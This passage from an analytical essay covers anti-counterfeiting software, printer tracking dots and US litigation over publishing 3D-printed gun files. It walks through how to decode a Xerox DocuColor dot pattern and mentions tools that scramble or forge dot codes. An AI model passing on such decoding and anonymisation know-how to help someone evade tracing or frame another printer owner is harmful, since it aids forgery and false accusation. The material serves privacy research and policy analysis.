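The 2002 figure comes from the Federal Reserve and U.S. Treasury's *Counterfeit Deterrence*. The 2005 figure matches the National Research Council's published dollar values, so it is not quite comparable with the first two, which count notes.

Most of the rise came before Photoshop CS went on sale, so the rise is not evidence that the software failed. Growth was slower afterwards, and the software may have helped, but growth would probably have slowed anyway once most small-scale forgers had switched to digital methods. A share can also rise because the police close printing presses, even if nobody prints more fakes at home.

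In dollars, however, digital counterfeiting grew from about $38 million in 2005 to about $53 million in 2013, which was 60 percent of the $88.7 million recovered that year. The system did not end counterfeiting with home equipment, although all the major inkjet manufacturers were supposed to be cooperating.

The copier block may have worked better. In 2005, counterfeits from copiers and laser printers were worth $2.9 million, compared with $35.1 million for inkjets. Forgers may have switched to inkjets because copiers blocked banknote copying. But inkjets were also much cheaper, and the $20 note had carried the circles for only about two years.

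### Total counterfeiting and its other causes

Total counterfeiting grew more slowly than the supply of money. Judson (2025), in *Estimating the Volume of Counterfeit U.S. Currency in Circulation*, gives the value of fakes that people passed in the United States, as well as the number of suspected counterfeits that Federal Reserve machines found among $100 notes:

| Fiscal year | Counterfeits passed in the US | Suspected counterfeits per million $100 notes processed |
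|---|---|---|
| 2000 | $39.7 million | 41.3 |
| 2004 | $43.4 million | 21.1 |
| 2008 | $64.1 million | 17.3 |
| 2012 | $80.6 million | 12.3 |
| 2016 | $81.6 million | 11.4 |
| 2020 | $99.6 million | 8.4 |
| 2023 | $102.0 million | 7.6 |

The value of counterfeit dollars passed rose about two and a half times, while the value of dollars in circulation worldwide more than quadrupled. Judson's best estimate is that about one note in 80,000 in the United States is counterfeit, compared with an official estimate of one in 10,000 from 2005 data. Part of the difference comes from a change in assumptions, because Judson is now more confident that a typical fake circulates for only about a month before it is detected.

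Judson gives some of the credit to more secure notes and better public education. The detection rate for counterfeit $100 notes fell fastest in the 2000s, as redesigned notes replaced older ones. Even a home printer without a detector cannot easily reproduce a watermark or ink that changes colour when the note tilts.

Police work also helped limit counterfeiting. Foreign seizures of fake dollars fell from $350 million in 1995 to $20 million in 2005, after the Secret Service closed large operations, particularly in Colombia. The agency made 4,900 arrests for counterfeiting in 2002 and seized digital equipment 555 times. The National Research Council gave the agency much of the credit for the low rate of counterfeiting.

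Counterfeiting has seen a similar decline in Europe. The authorities withdrew 444,000 counterfeit euro notes in 2025, or 14 for every million genuine ones, according to the ECB's *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes remains low in 2025* (2026). The National Research Council had reported a rate of 65 per million about twenty years earlier. The ECB began issuing a more secure series of notes in 2013, so the software does not explain the whole decline there either.

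Comparing counterfeiting rates between countries does not isolate the system's effect. In 2005 a specialist from the banknote printer De La Rue told the National Research Council that there were about 5 counterfeits per million US notes, 160 per million British notes and 1,000 per million Canadian notes. All three countries belonged to the central banks' group, so membership alone cannot explain the differences. The estimates are also rough. The official estimate for US notes in 2005 was one in 10,000, or 100 per million, which is twenty times the specialist's figure.

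The National Research Council was sure that the blocks deterred casual forgers, though it had no way to measure the effect, and it did not think they could stop a determined hacker. Many home counterfeiters have clearly not been deterred. In 2023, nearly 90 percent of fake notes of $20 and below were low-quality, the kind people typically make with inkjet printers or copiers.

Companies could in principle count how often their products refuse a job, but the products would have to send back information about their users. The central banks promised that the system would not track anyone, which makes its effect harder to measure.

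### Lawful pictures and secret code

American rules allow people to print a colour picture of a banknote if it is one-sided and much smaller or larger than the real thing. Software that refuses to open the file blocks the user before they have chosen a size, so it also stops artists, teachers and magazine designers with a lawful purpose. Central banks responded by offering approved images for download. These suit somebody who needs a standard picture of a $20 note, but not an artist who wants to photograph a crumpled one and edit the result.

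Adobe told customers that the detector slowed its software by only a fraction of a second, and most users probably never encounter it. But Stephen Burns, who led a group of Photoshop users in San Diego, thought the government should fight counterfeiting itself instead of putting its powers into commercial software. Other customers feared that Adobe would go on to block copyrighted or adult images.

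The central banks considered a modest form of function creep. The 1998 minutes record, without an explanation of how, that the watermark might also be useful for interfering with internet searches. The group's stated mission remains limited to protecting banknotes.

The central banks have consistently said that the system does not track users. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group adds that independent tests found no effect on privacy, but its statement does not name the testers. Users have to take these claims largely on trust because the code is secret.

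## Colour laser printers that mark every page

Banknote detectors miss some forgeries, so manufacturers also gave the police a way to trace them. Nearly all colour laser printers and copiers print a pattern of tiny yellow dots on every colour page, and the dots identify the machine. A 1998 US government tender required colour printers to have a tracing system, so that agents could find the machine if its banknote detector failed or a forger got around it. The blog post *At CNN, "U.S. offers download of new $50 bill"* (2004) quotes an Associated Press report on the tender.

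The yellow dots are about a tenth of a millimetre wide and hard to see on white paper. They look black under blue light, and an ordinary flatbed scanner picks them up if the user keeps only the blue part of the image. Schoen (2007) explains in *Decoding Identifying Printer Information* that the pattern repeats across the whole page, and that several copies fit on a banknote-sized piece of paper. Colour inkjet printers do not add the dots, and laser printers usually leave them off black-and-white pages.

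### How the public learned about the dots

Forensic examiners were writing about the marks in their journals by 1999, but most printer owners had never heard of them. In October 2004 the Dutch online magazine Webwereld reported that the police were using the marks. According to EDRi's *Secret code added to most colour prints* (2004), a spokesman for the national police confirmed this and said the method had worked, but gave no details. Anonymous sources told Webwereld that the railway police were investigating a gang suspected of forging train tickets. Members of the Dutch parliament asked the economics minister to name the manufacturers involved and explain why they kept the marks secret.

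EFF then asked its supporters to send in test pages. Its researchers compared pages from different printers and printed the same page repeatedly on one printer. Tom's Hardware's *Electronic Frontier Foundation decodes printer tracking dots* reports that the right-hand part of the pattern stayed the same each time, while other parts changed in small steps. The constant part identified the machine, and the changing part gave the date and time.

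In October 2005, EFF announced that it had broken the code, but only for Xerox's DocuColor printers, as *Tiny Dots Show Where and When You Made Your Print* describes. Dell's code later proved to be the same pattern turned 90 degrees. Schoen, who worked on the project, reported in 2007 that the team had partly read the code that Epson and Konica Minolta used, but Canon's dots still looked chaotic.

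Investigators can use a printer's code without decoding it. Many printers do not record the date or time, so they print the same pattern on every page. Two pages with the same pattern probably came from the same machine.

### Decoding one page

A DocuColor pattern is a grid of 15 columns and 8 rows. EFF's *DocuColor Tracking Dot Decoding Guide* explains the rules for reading it, and EFF (2005) turned them into a program. Each column holds one number, which is the sum of the values of its dots. A dot in the bottom row is worth 1, and the value doubles with each row above that, reaching 64 in the seventh. The top row and the leftmost column only catch reading errors.

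The example uses values from a secret National Security Agency (NSA) report that Reality Winner, an employee of an NSA contractor, leaked in 2017. Snopes reports that the security blog Errata Security read the dots from the scan published by the news site The Intercept. The grid is a reconstruction from the numbers in the blog post. Columns 3, 4, 9 and 10 are blank because they do not encode any of those numbers, so the dots there and in the checking cells may differ from the original.

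| | 1 (check) | 2 (minute) | 3 | 4 | 5 (hour) | 6 (day) | 7 (month) | 8 (year) | 9 | 10 | 11 (serial) | 12 (serial) | 13 (serial) | 14 (serial) | 15 (model?) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Check** | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | | ● | ● | ● |
| **64** | ● | | | | | | | | | | | | | | |
| **32** | | | | | | | | | | | | ● | ● | | ● |
| **16** | | ● | | | | | | ● | | | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● |
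| **8** | ● | | | | | ● | | | | | | | | ● | |
| **4** | | ● | | | ● | | ● | | | | | ● | ● | ● | ● |
| **2** | | | | | ● | | | | | | ● | | | | ● |
| **1** | | | | | | ● | ● | ● | | | | | ● | ● | |

| Column | Sum of the dots | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 + 4 = 20 | Minute |
| 5 | 4 + 2 = 6 | Hour |
| 6 | 8 + 1 = 9 | Day |
| 7 | 4 + 1 = 5 | Month |
| 8 | 16 + 1 = 17 | Year |
| 11 | 16 + 2 = 18 | Last two digits of the serial number |
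| 12 | 32 + 16 + 4 = 52 | Fifth and sixth digits |
| 13 | 32 + 16 + 4 + 1 = 53 | Third and fourth digits |
| 14 | 16 + 8 + 4 + 1 = 29 | First two digits |
| 15 | 32 + 16 + 4 + 2 = 54 | Uncertain; the blog read it as the model |

The printer therefore printed this page at 6:20 on 9 May 2017, if its clock was right. The printer's serial number, read from column 14 back to column 11, was 29535218.

The printer uses the checking cells to give every column, and every row except the top one, an odd number of dots. The minute in column 2 takes two dots, so the printer adds a third in the top row. The row for 8 has two dots, in columns 6 and 14, so the printer adds a third in column 1.

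If a smudge hides the dot in column 7 that counts as 4, the month reads as 1, or January. But column 7 now has two dots and the row for 4 has six, and both counts should be odd. The column and the row cross at one cell, so the error must be there, and the reader can restore the dot. If two or more cells are wrong, the program usually cannot repair them.

### The manufacturers' tracing scheme

The tracing system belonged to the Japan Business Machine Makers Association (JBMA), the trade association that worked with the central banks on copiers. Armand (1995) wrote in the letter to Greenspan that the association had developed the system voluntarily.

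The companies had commercial reasons to volunteer. Peter Crean, a Xerox researcher, said in 2004 that Xerox had created its code because several countries were uneasy about letting it sell its machines there. Another Xerox spokesman, quoted by Snopes, said the technology was often required for doing business internationally. No United States law seems to have required companies to add the marks or forbidden them to stop (abstract reproduced in Schneier, 2014, *Analysis of Printer Watermarking Techniques*).

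Draft rules from 1997, which EFF obtained through a records request, describe how the police were to read the marks. The association supplied a floppy disk containing a program called BITMAP, which analysed a scan of a suspect note on an ordinary personal computer. Only a country's central bank or central police headquarters could ask for it. The association would check each request with the study group's secretary or the country's embassy in Japan. One official in each country had to promise to track every copy and to be the only person who asked about the details.

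The disk came with a manual and a list of contacts at each manufacturer, which the association would update every year. According to *Tracking dots in printers*, a history based on government documents, each company also sent the association a list of its codes every year. The 1997 draft mentions only the contact list.

The police seem to have needed the manufacturers' help as well as the software. The draft describes BITMAP as a way to identify the specific copier, but *Tracking dots in printers* concludes that it identified only the manufacturer. In *Agenda/Summary for Plenary Meeting*, Stone (1998) told the central banks that copier companies would keep helping to identify specific machines at no extra charge.

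The association had paid for the software on its own and now wanted to share the cost. It proposed charging each country 500,000 yen for the first upgrade and 200,000 yen for later ones. Its budget assumed that 22 countries would sign up in 1998 and eight more in 1999. *Tracking dots in printers* reports that 23 countries were receiving the disks by 1998, which is close to the forecast.

Some manufacturers seem to have been slow to help. In 1997 an American official told the Secret Service to take complaints about response times to the association. Delegates were asked, in minutes circulated by the Bank for International Settlements (1998), to report any trouble getting information from a company. Unlike the Stationers' Company, a copier company gained little from helping the authorities, because the machines it traced belonged to its own customers.

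### When the marking began

Accounts of when the dots originated differ by almost a decade. Anzuoni, in *Tracing Paper*, credits the joint venture Fuji Xerox with the first version in the mid-1980s and says Japan was the first country to require traceable codes. Crean's recollection also points to about 1984. *Tracking dots in printers* dates the system to 1993.

These dates probably refer to different things. Xerox could have developed a code for its own machines in the 1980s, years before the industry had a common way to read every manufacturer's codes. The shared scheme seems to date from 1993, when the central banks formed their study group, and Armand described it as already operational in July 1995.

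The mid-1980s date is weaker because it rests mainly on what company representatives said about 20 years later. The forensic paper *Class Characteristics of Counterfeit Protection System Codes of Color Laser Copiers* (2001) links the codes to the improvement in colour copiers at the end of the 1980s, so the late 1980s is a more cautious estimate for when marked machines came into ordinary use.

### What the police have gained from tracing

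To trace a page, the police first identify the machine that printed it, and then they need a sales record that leads to its owner. In the United States, the Secret Service decodes the marks on a suspected forgery and contacts the manufacturer. Xerox kept a customer database and shared the information.

The method can produce strong evidence when the police already have a suspect machine. Shell (1999), in *Forensic Evidence Relative to Canon Full-Colour Photocopies*, describes a case in which police seized bundles of fake Canadian $5 and $20 notes from a house and suspected they had been made on a Canon copier. The code linked the copies to the copier, and examiners also found a lasting image on the copier's drum that confirmed it had copied a banknote.

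Tracing a printer to its buyer often fails. Canton (2008) reports in *Tracking counterfeits through laser printers* that two Dutch police officers investigating forged train tickets visited a distributor to ask who had bought a particular printer. The company knew only which batch it had come in, so the officers left with sales details for about 100 printers. Some sellers keep better records. In 2005 the British retailer dabs.com told OUT-LAW, a legal news service, that it had not known about the marks but could match a serial number to a delivery address. A buyer who pays cash for a second-hand printer may leave no record.

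European police added a central service to the national ones. *Tracking dots in printers* reports that by 2003 the Council of the European Union had agreed to fund a BITMAP centre at Europol, the EU's police agency. Its database would hold decoded marks along with personal data on people and companies connected to them. By 2009 Europol was decoding marks for other police forces and training their staff, including some from Russia. Czech police experts named Ukraine and Turkey as frequent users.

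By 2007 Europol was handling more of these requests about documents than about counterfeit euros, according to the same history. This is function creep, since the central banks and manufacturers had justified the system by the need to protect banknotes. Many of the documents may have been forged passports or permits, which the public would probably want the police to investigate, but the same method also works on leaflets.

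The requests show that police found the service useful, but not how often it led to a conviction. Stone reported in 1998 that tracing had helped a number of police forces solve crimes or convict counterfeiters, but gave no figures. The sources contain no count of cases that police would have lost without the dots. The method also misses much home counterfeiting, because inkjets produced most digital counterfeits in the United States in 2005.

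Secrecy probably weakened deterrence too, because the dots could deter only forgers who knew about them, and those forgers could buy an inkjet printer instead.

### Hiding the dots

In 2007, EFF considered how an owner might defeat the marks. Adding random specks would not work if software could tell them from the real dots. Printing a dot in every possible position might work, because every page would then have the same full grid. Schoen was unsure whether the added dots would look enough like the printer's own.

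Researchers at the Dresden University of Technology produced software in 2018 that finds the dots, decodes them and can scramble the pattern so that nobody can trace the print, according to TU Dresden's *Yellow dots identify printers* (2018). They collected 1,286 prints from 141 printers by 18 manufacturers, and found a pattern that nobody had described before. *Forensic Analysis and Anonymisation of Printed Documents* (Richter, Escher and colleagues, 2018) explains that other forensic methods, which look for flaws in a printer's output, usually identify only the model, while the dots can identify the individual machine.

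The tool does not recognise every printer. Anzuoni, who runs a small press, tried it on pages from two Xerox machines and it found nothing, although one page visibly had dots. Manufacturers may also use marks that are not dots. Techdirt's *Researchers Reveal Details Of Printer Tracking Dots* reports that EFF stopped updating its list of printers in 2017 and warned that all recent colour laser printers probably print some kind of tracking code. A person who removes the dots therefore cannot be sure the page is anonymous.

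The Dresden software also lets users print their own dot patterns. Someone might use this to copy the code of another person's printer and shift suspicion to its owner, so a matching code alone should not be enough to convict anyone.

### What identified Reality Winner

The FBI's account does not support the common claim that the dots exposed Winner, who worked for a contractor at a government facility in Georgia. TU Dresden's announcement, for example, stated that investigators had reportedly used the dots to identify her and secure her conviction.

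*Criminal Complaint* (Garrick, 2017) gives the FBI's reasons for arresting Winner. On 30 May 2017 The Intercept, a news outlet, gave a copy of the report to the agency that had written it. The pages looked folded or creased, which suggested that somebody had printed them and carried them out of a secure area. The agency checked its records and found that six people had printed the report. It then searched their desk computers and found that only Winner had exchanged emails with the outlet. On 3 June she admitted to an FBI agent that she had printed the report and mailed it.

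Other evidence pointed to Winner. emptywheel's *Maddow's Forgery and Mistaken Timing* quotes a search-warrant affidavit stating that she searched for the report on the agency's system on 9 May and printed no other intelligence report that month. According to Mic's *The 'Intercept' faces criticism after arrest of suspected NSA leaker Reality Winner*, a reporter told a government contractor that the document came by post from Augusta, where Winner lived. Mic also reports that she had signed up for an Intercept podcast from her work computer.

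Garrick never mentions the dots, but the affidavit contained only enough evidence to justify an arrest, so the agency may have read them too. If so, it could have compared the printer and time they encoded with its own records and perhaps picked out one of the six people. However, the records already listed everyone who had printed the report, and Fortune (2017) considered the traces on the work computers a far bigger giveaway. Winner pleaded guilty in 2018, so there was no trial to establish what role the dots had played.

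Investigators had no such marks to work with in 1971, when activists stole files from an FBI office in Pennsylvania and sent copies to newspapers. Anzuoni recounts that Xerox helped the FBI identify the copier as a Xerox 660 and supplied a list of customers who leased that model, but then refused to cooperate further. If each copy had carried a serial number, Xerox could have named a single customer. The FBI put more than 200 agents on the case but never prosecuted anyone.

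### The case for a mark that blocks nothing

The main argument for the dots is that they do not block lawful printing. The detector in section one's hypothetical city blocked thousands of lawful jobs, but with dots a teacher could still print a giant $20 bill. The manufacturer does not have to program the printer to recognise money, and the mark also works on forged tickets or certificates that no detector would recognise. The Secret Service has said it uses the information only when investigating a crime.

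The drawback is that the printer marks all 999,900 lawful jobs as well as the 100 forgeries, and owners can't choose which documents are traceable. Britain's rule that people who printed papers must put their names on them was at least public, and Parliament had debated it, whereas most owners of colour printers never learned about the dots.

EFF lawyer Lee Tien pointed to people who secretly circulate political or religious pamphlets and depend on the anonymity of paper. The marks could help a government find them. FindLaw's *Printers and Privacy* likewise compares laser printers to the printing press. The police still need a sales record to link a printer to a person. This offers some protection, but less to someone who prints at home than to someone who uses a busy copy shop.

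EFF warned that no American law prevented the Secret Service from using the marks to trace documents other than currency, and that customers had only their printer manufacturer's privacy policy to protect them. Schoen reports that Secret Service agents visited one printer owner who had asked how to turn the tracking off. In response, a project at the MIT Media Lab urged people to make the same request to manufacturers, and thousands did.

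The authorities may not remain the only ones able to read a secret code. A Secret Service official claimed that the agency was the only American body able to decode the marks, and USA Today repeated the claim in 2008, three years after EFF put its decoder online. Anyone, including a foreign government or a private employer, could read the dots on the pages that The Intercept published. Hidden marks on AI-generated content raise similar questions about who can read them.

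In the European Parliament, the Finnish Green member Satu Hassi asked whether the marks broke EU law. Franco Frattini, the commissioner for justice, replied in January 2008 that he knew of no national or EU law specifically about tracking in printers and copiers, and that the marks did not necessarily include personal data (Frattini, 2008, *Answer given by Mr Frattini on behalf of the Commission*). But he added that if the marks made individuals identifiable, processing the information might violate the rights to privacy and data protection. The EU's data protection rules applied whatever the technology.

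The answer was more cautious than later accounts suggest. It was one commissioner's reply to a written question, though TU Dresden attributes it to the European Parliament as a conclusion. It also left the main point unsettled. A serial number on a page does not name anyone, but it can identify a person once a manufacturer or shop matches it with a customer's address, and the scheme depends on that match.

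### Romania's typewriters

Romania's controls on typewriters under its communist leader Nicolae Ceaușescu were harsher, though the evidence for the details is thin. A 1983 decree reportedly required people to register their typewriters with the police and provide a sample of the type. The source for the sample requirement is often someone's recollection, such as a reader's comment below Schneier's post.

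A rule that put samples of each typewriter's type on file would make ordinary typewriters traceable. Typewriters develop small irregularities, such as a chipped character or one that sits too high, so an examiner could compare an anonymous letter with the samples. The police would not need a hidden code or a manufacturer's help.

The two systems differ most in who knows about the tracing and who holds the records. A Romanian typewriter owner who had handed in a sample would know that the police could trace a letter, and fear of this might be enough to stop the owner from writing one. With laser printers, the records that connect a machine to a buyer are spread among manufacturers and shops, and the police have to ask for them, which makes a general search for dissidents harder. But the dots are more precise than worn type, since they can record the minute of printing, and the system works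 without the owner doing anything.

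## Attempts to stop the publication of 3D-printed gun files

Police can often trace a factory-made gun to the shop that first sold it, but a gun made at home on a 3D printer leaves no record of a sale and usually has no serial number. 3D printers build objects in layers from digital designs, so American officials tried to stop people from publishing designs for guns. The federal government treated posting a gun file online as exporting a weapon, and several states later made it an offence to share one.

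### The Liberator and the State Department's letter

Cody Wilson, a law student in Texas, founded Defense Distributed in 2012 to publish gun designs. That December, Thingiverse, a popular site for sharing 3D designs, removed its gun files after the school shooting in Newtown, Connecticut. Wilson's group set up its own site, DEFCAD, to host such files. In May 2013 the group posted files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol, and people downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days.

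The State Department, which licenses exports of military equipment, wrote to Defense Distributed on 8 May. It warned that the files might be technical data that required an export licence, and told the company to take them down and apply for a ruling. The company complied. The department took about two years to rule, and by then the company had sued.

Posting a file online can count as an export because the arms rules define exporting partly by who receives the information. Showing technical data to a foreigner is an export even if both people are in the United States, and a public website makes it available to foreigners everywhere. The rules exempted information in the public domain, but the department said people needed approval before putting technical data there, so the export licence worked as a prior restraint on publishing gun files.

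The rules did not stop Americans from giving the files to one another. Federal law also generally lets people make guns for their own use, so many Americans who wanted the files could lawfully have used them.

### The first lawsuit and the 2018 settlement

Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, sued the State Department in Texas in May 2015 and asked the court to let them publish the files while the case continued. The trial judge refused, and in September 2016 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, upheld the refusal by two votes to one. The majority did not decide whether the files were speech. It reasoned that anything the company posted during the case would stay online forever, even if the government won. Judge Edith Jones dissented, calling the department's action a prior restraint.

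The parties settled in June 2018, before any court had definitively answered the free-speech question, as the law-journal article *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) explains. The department, now under the Trump administration, agreed to let the company publish the files and to pay almost $40,000 of its legal costs. They went back online in late July.

### The states' injunctions

Eight states and the District of Columbia sued in Seattle on 30 July 2018. The next day Judge Robert Lasnik blocked the federal government from carrying out the settlement, and in August he extended the order. The government argued that the files were already available elsewhere. Lasnik answered that posting them openly could still do harm, even if a determined searcher could already find a copy in an obscure part of the internet.

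But the states were using an export rule to protect their own residents, and it was badly suited to that purpose. Lasnik's order kept the files off the open internet, but Americans could still mail or email them within the country. From August to November, Defense Distributed sold the files through its website and mailed them to customers on USB drives and SD cards, according to *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), a ruling by the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey.

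In November 2019 Lasnik cancelled the State Department's change of policy because the department had not adequately explained it. In January 2020 the government tried again with a formal rule that moved most non-military guns, and the related files, from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's. The Commerce Department's notice argued that these guns had a large civilian market for hunting and sport, and denied that the transfer was deregulation. More than twenty states sued, and in March another Seattle judge blocked the part of the rule that covered gun files.

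The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, lifted that injunction on 27 April 2021, according to *Transfer of 3D Printed Gun Technology and Software to the EAR* (2021), a summary by the law firm Thompson Hine. The majority held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing the State Department's decision to remove an item from its list. The transfer took effect on 26 May (Federal Register, 2021). The states had kept the files under the stricter rules for more than a year, but they lost the case without a ruling on whether the new rule was adequate.

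### What the Commerce rule covers

The Commerce Department normally does not control information that somebody has published without restrictions, including on the internet. Gun files are an exception. Under the rule, in the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, export controls still apply to a file that meets three conditions:

- it is for producing a complete firearm, or its frame or receiver, the part that American law treats as the gun itself;
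- somebody has made it available by posting it on the internet;
- it is ready for insertion into a 3D printer, a computer-controlled milling machine or similar equipment.

The third condition could have left a loophole for files that needed one more conversion. The Commerce Department closed much of it in guidance that International Trade Insights' *After 9th Circuit Mandate BIS Formally Assumes Jurisdiction over 3D Printed Firearms* (2021) summarises. A file in any format counts if a program can turn it into code that makes a controlled gun. None of the usual licence exceptions applies, and files posted before the transfer also need a licence.

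A licence to post the files on an open web page would have to cover readers in every country, so the practical alternative for a publisher is to check who downloads them. Defense Distributed resumed online distribution in 2020, encrypting the transfers and screening users. It turns away people outside the United States, and people in New Jersey who have no federal firearms licence.

### Code as speech: the encryption cases

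The same Commerce rule has an exception for published encryption software, left over from a dispute in the 1990s. The US government feared that foreign enemies would use strong encryption, so it required a licence to export the software and treated posting the code online as an export. Three appeals courts then considered whether code is speech.

In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a professor wanted to publish an encryption program without first getting a licence. The Ninth Circuit ruled for him two to one. It distinguished source code, which programmers write and read, from object code, the machine-language version that computers run. The court held that source code was expressive because cryptographers used it to explain and test their ideas. But the court withdrew the opinion for a rehearing that never took place, so *Bernstein* is not binding.

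The Sixth Circuit went further in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another professor's challenge to the same rules. It held that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protects source code, which it compared to a musical score that most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. The court thought judges should consider what the code does at the next step, when they decide whether the government's reasons justify the restriction. It sent the case back without deciding whether the encryption rules passed that test.

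*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) concerned a program for unlocking encrypted DVDs. The publisher Eric Corley had posted it online, in breach of a federal anti-circumvention law. The Second Circuit agreed that code can be speech when programmers use it to communicate with each other. It still upheld the law, because Congress had targeted the program's ability to unlock DVDs rather than any idea the code expressed.

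### New Jersey's law and the publisher's reply

In July 2018, New Jersey's attorney general, Gurbir Grewal, demanded that Defense Distributed stop publishing gun files for the state's residents. According to Reason, he wrote that posting them was "no different than driving to New Jersey and handing out hard-copy files". He also urged its internet providers, potential gatekeepers in Kraakman's sense, to stop serving the company.

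That November, New Jersey made it a crime to distribute such files to anyone in the state who is not a registered or licensed gun manufacturer. The law covers digital models that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun or certain parts.

The publishers sued in Texas and later in New Jersey. They argued that New Jersey was restricting speech because of its content (Reason, 2019) and had written the law to silence one company. At the signing ceremony, Grewal named Wilson and warned, "we will come after you."

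The states argue that a file which makes a machine produce a gun is closer to a tool than to a pamphlet. The Third Circuit partly accepted this on 12 February 2026. It held that the First Amendment can cover code, but that a publisher must show that the particular use of the code expresses or communicates ideas. Judge Cheryl Krause rejected *Junger*'s comparison with music because a score has no purely functional use. She borrowed law professor Orin Kerr's example that robbing a bank may be an excellent way to teach bank robbery, but that does not make it protected speech.

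Under the court's test, judges consider the technical nature of the code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, the code's purpose, and what, if anything, it communicates. The company's complaint did not give enough of this information; for example, it did not explain which of its files could program a printer. The company had also declined the trial judge's offer to let it add the missing facts. The appeals court therefore upheld the dismissal.

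Krause compared gun files to aeronautical charts, which some courts have treated as products rather than speech. But in the chart cases, people sued over errors in the charts after crashes. Those cases did not involve a state forbidding publication, so the comparison does not settle whether a state may do so.

In their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Blackman and Flores, 2026), which asks the Supreme Court to hear the case, the company's lawyers reply that the files store information, like blueprints, and do not run by themselves. They say a person also needs other software, equipment and materials, and has to exercise judgment. *Corley* partly answers this argument, because the Second Circuit held that a momentary human action, such as starting a program, does not turn a function into speech. How much skill a person needs after downloading a gun file could therefore matter a great deal,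 but no court has yet examined it in this case.

The lawyers' main legal objection is that, under the Third Circuit's test, a publisher who cannot first show that the code is expressive loses before the state has to justify restricting it. Under *Junger*, the First Amendment covers code that communicates ideas, and the government must then justify the restriction. A publisher who wins on this point might still lose the case, because *Corley* shows that a court can treat code as speech and still uphold a restriction on it.

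Supporters on both sides have sometimes overstated the ruling. The title of Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026) goes further than the court, which did not decide whether Defense Distributed's files are speech, or whether the law would survive if they are. Everytown is a gun-control group that filed a brief in the case. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) observed that the decision even improved technology companies' chances of claiming protection for expressive code.

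### Where the litigation stands

The case also led to an unusual disagreement between courts over where it should be heard. A Texas judge transferred the claims against New Jersey to a court in that state in 2021. The Fifth Circuit ruled in 2022 that the transfer was a mistake, but it could only ask for the claims to be returned, and the New Jersey court refused. The Third Circuit upheld that refusal.

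Defense Distributed asked the Supreme Court in August 2026 to consider both the transfer dispute and the free-speech question about code. New Jersey at first chose not to respond, but the Court requested a response on 24 September. The state filed its opposition on 25 November, according to the Court's docket, *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026). At the start of December the justices had not decided whether to take the case. They could take it for the transfer dispute alone, which would leave the free-speech question open.

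Other courts have begun to use the Third Circuit's test. Two weeks after the Third Circuit's ruling, a federal judge in Florida adopted it in a case brought by CTRLPew, a publisher of gun files. The judge refused the company temporary protection because, like Defense Distributed, it had not supplied enough facts about its code. In a separate case, California and San Francisco sued CTRLPew and another publisher, the Gatalog Foundation, on 6 February 2026, according to the California Attorney General's *Ghost Gun Crackdown* (2026).

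### State laws in 2026

In January 2026, New Jersey added a second offence, possessing gun files with intent to make a gun. The New Jersey Senate Law and Public Safety Committee's *Statement to Senate, No. 3894* (2025) records that lawmakers added the intent requirement to the original bill and reduced the penalty. Without that requirement, a journalist or researcher who saved a file could have committed a crime.

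In March Washington restricted sharing and possessing "digital firearm manufacturing code". The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2320* (2026) defines the term in words close to New Jersey's. FOX 13 Seattle's *3D printing enthusiasts worry over broad language in WA 'ghost gun' bill* reported that hobbyists worried the law could cover files for props and models. The law defines a firearm as a device that can fire a projectile with an explosive, so a file for a solid plastic prop should fall outside it, though this may be less certain for a file for a detailed replica.

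Colorado came close to passing a similar law. The House passed a version of *House Bill 26-1144* that banned giving gun files to people in the state, but the sponsors dropped the clause after Governor Jared Polis told them he would veto it, according to the Craig Daily Press' *To avoid governor's veto, Colorado Democrats drop key provision from bill* (2026). Polis's office did not explain the objection, though critics had argued that the clause infringed free speech. The final version of *House Bill 26-1144* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026) bans printing guns and certain components but does not cover the files. Senator Tom Sullivan, a sponsor, signalled that he would try again after Polis leaves office in 2027.

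| Measure | What it restricts | Main exemptions | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey, 2018 | Distributing gun files to people in the state | Recipients registered or licensed as manufacturers | Second-degree crime, normally five to ten years in prison |
| New Jersey, 2026 | Possessing gun files with intent to make a gun or certain parts | Licensed or registered manufacturers | Up to 18 months in prison, a fine of up to $10,000, or both |
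| Washington, 2026 | Sharing or possessing gun files | Federally licensed manufacturers, and dealers licensed only for repairs | $500 for a first offence, criminal charges for repeated ones |
| Colorado, House version | Offering to sell or distributing gun files to people in the state | Federally licensed manufacturers and accredited gunsmithing courses | Civil infraction |
| Colorado, final law | Printing guns and certain components, but not sharing files | Federally licensed manufacturers and accredited gunsmithing courses | Misdemeanour, then a felony for repeated offences |

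This account of Washington's exemptions and penalties relies on *Washington HB 2320*, a summary by the legislation-tracking service PolicyRisk. Colorado also explicitly exempted props and non-functioning guns, so hobbyists there avoid the uncertainty that worried hobbyists in Washington.

Publishers of gun files can be liable under a California law that, since 1 January 2026, has made it an offence to facilitate someone else's unlawful manufacture of a gun. The law also allows civil suits, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Releases Informational Bulletin on New Ghost Gun Laws*. A publisher's liability depends on an unlawful act, although the publisher may not know what each reader will do.

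### What the controls achieved

The Liberator files remained available after the 2013 letter, which bound only the company. People who had downloaded them put copies on file-sharing sites within days. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit predicted that any new files would likewise remain online permanently. Defense Distributed's lawyers now claim millions of downloads from its two periods of open publication, in 2012–2013 and 2018, though the company has an interest in reporting a large number.

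The controls did change how identifiable publishers behaved. Defense Distributed took its files down after the 2013 letter and again in 2018, and it still screens out unlicensed people in New Jersey. As Cheng would expect, the company was easier to regulate than the anonymous people who held copies. Deleted files are also easy to replace, unlike the illegal presses that the Stationers' Company destroyed.

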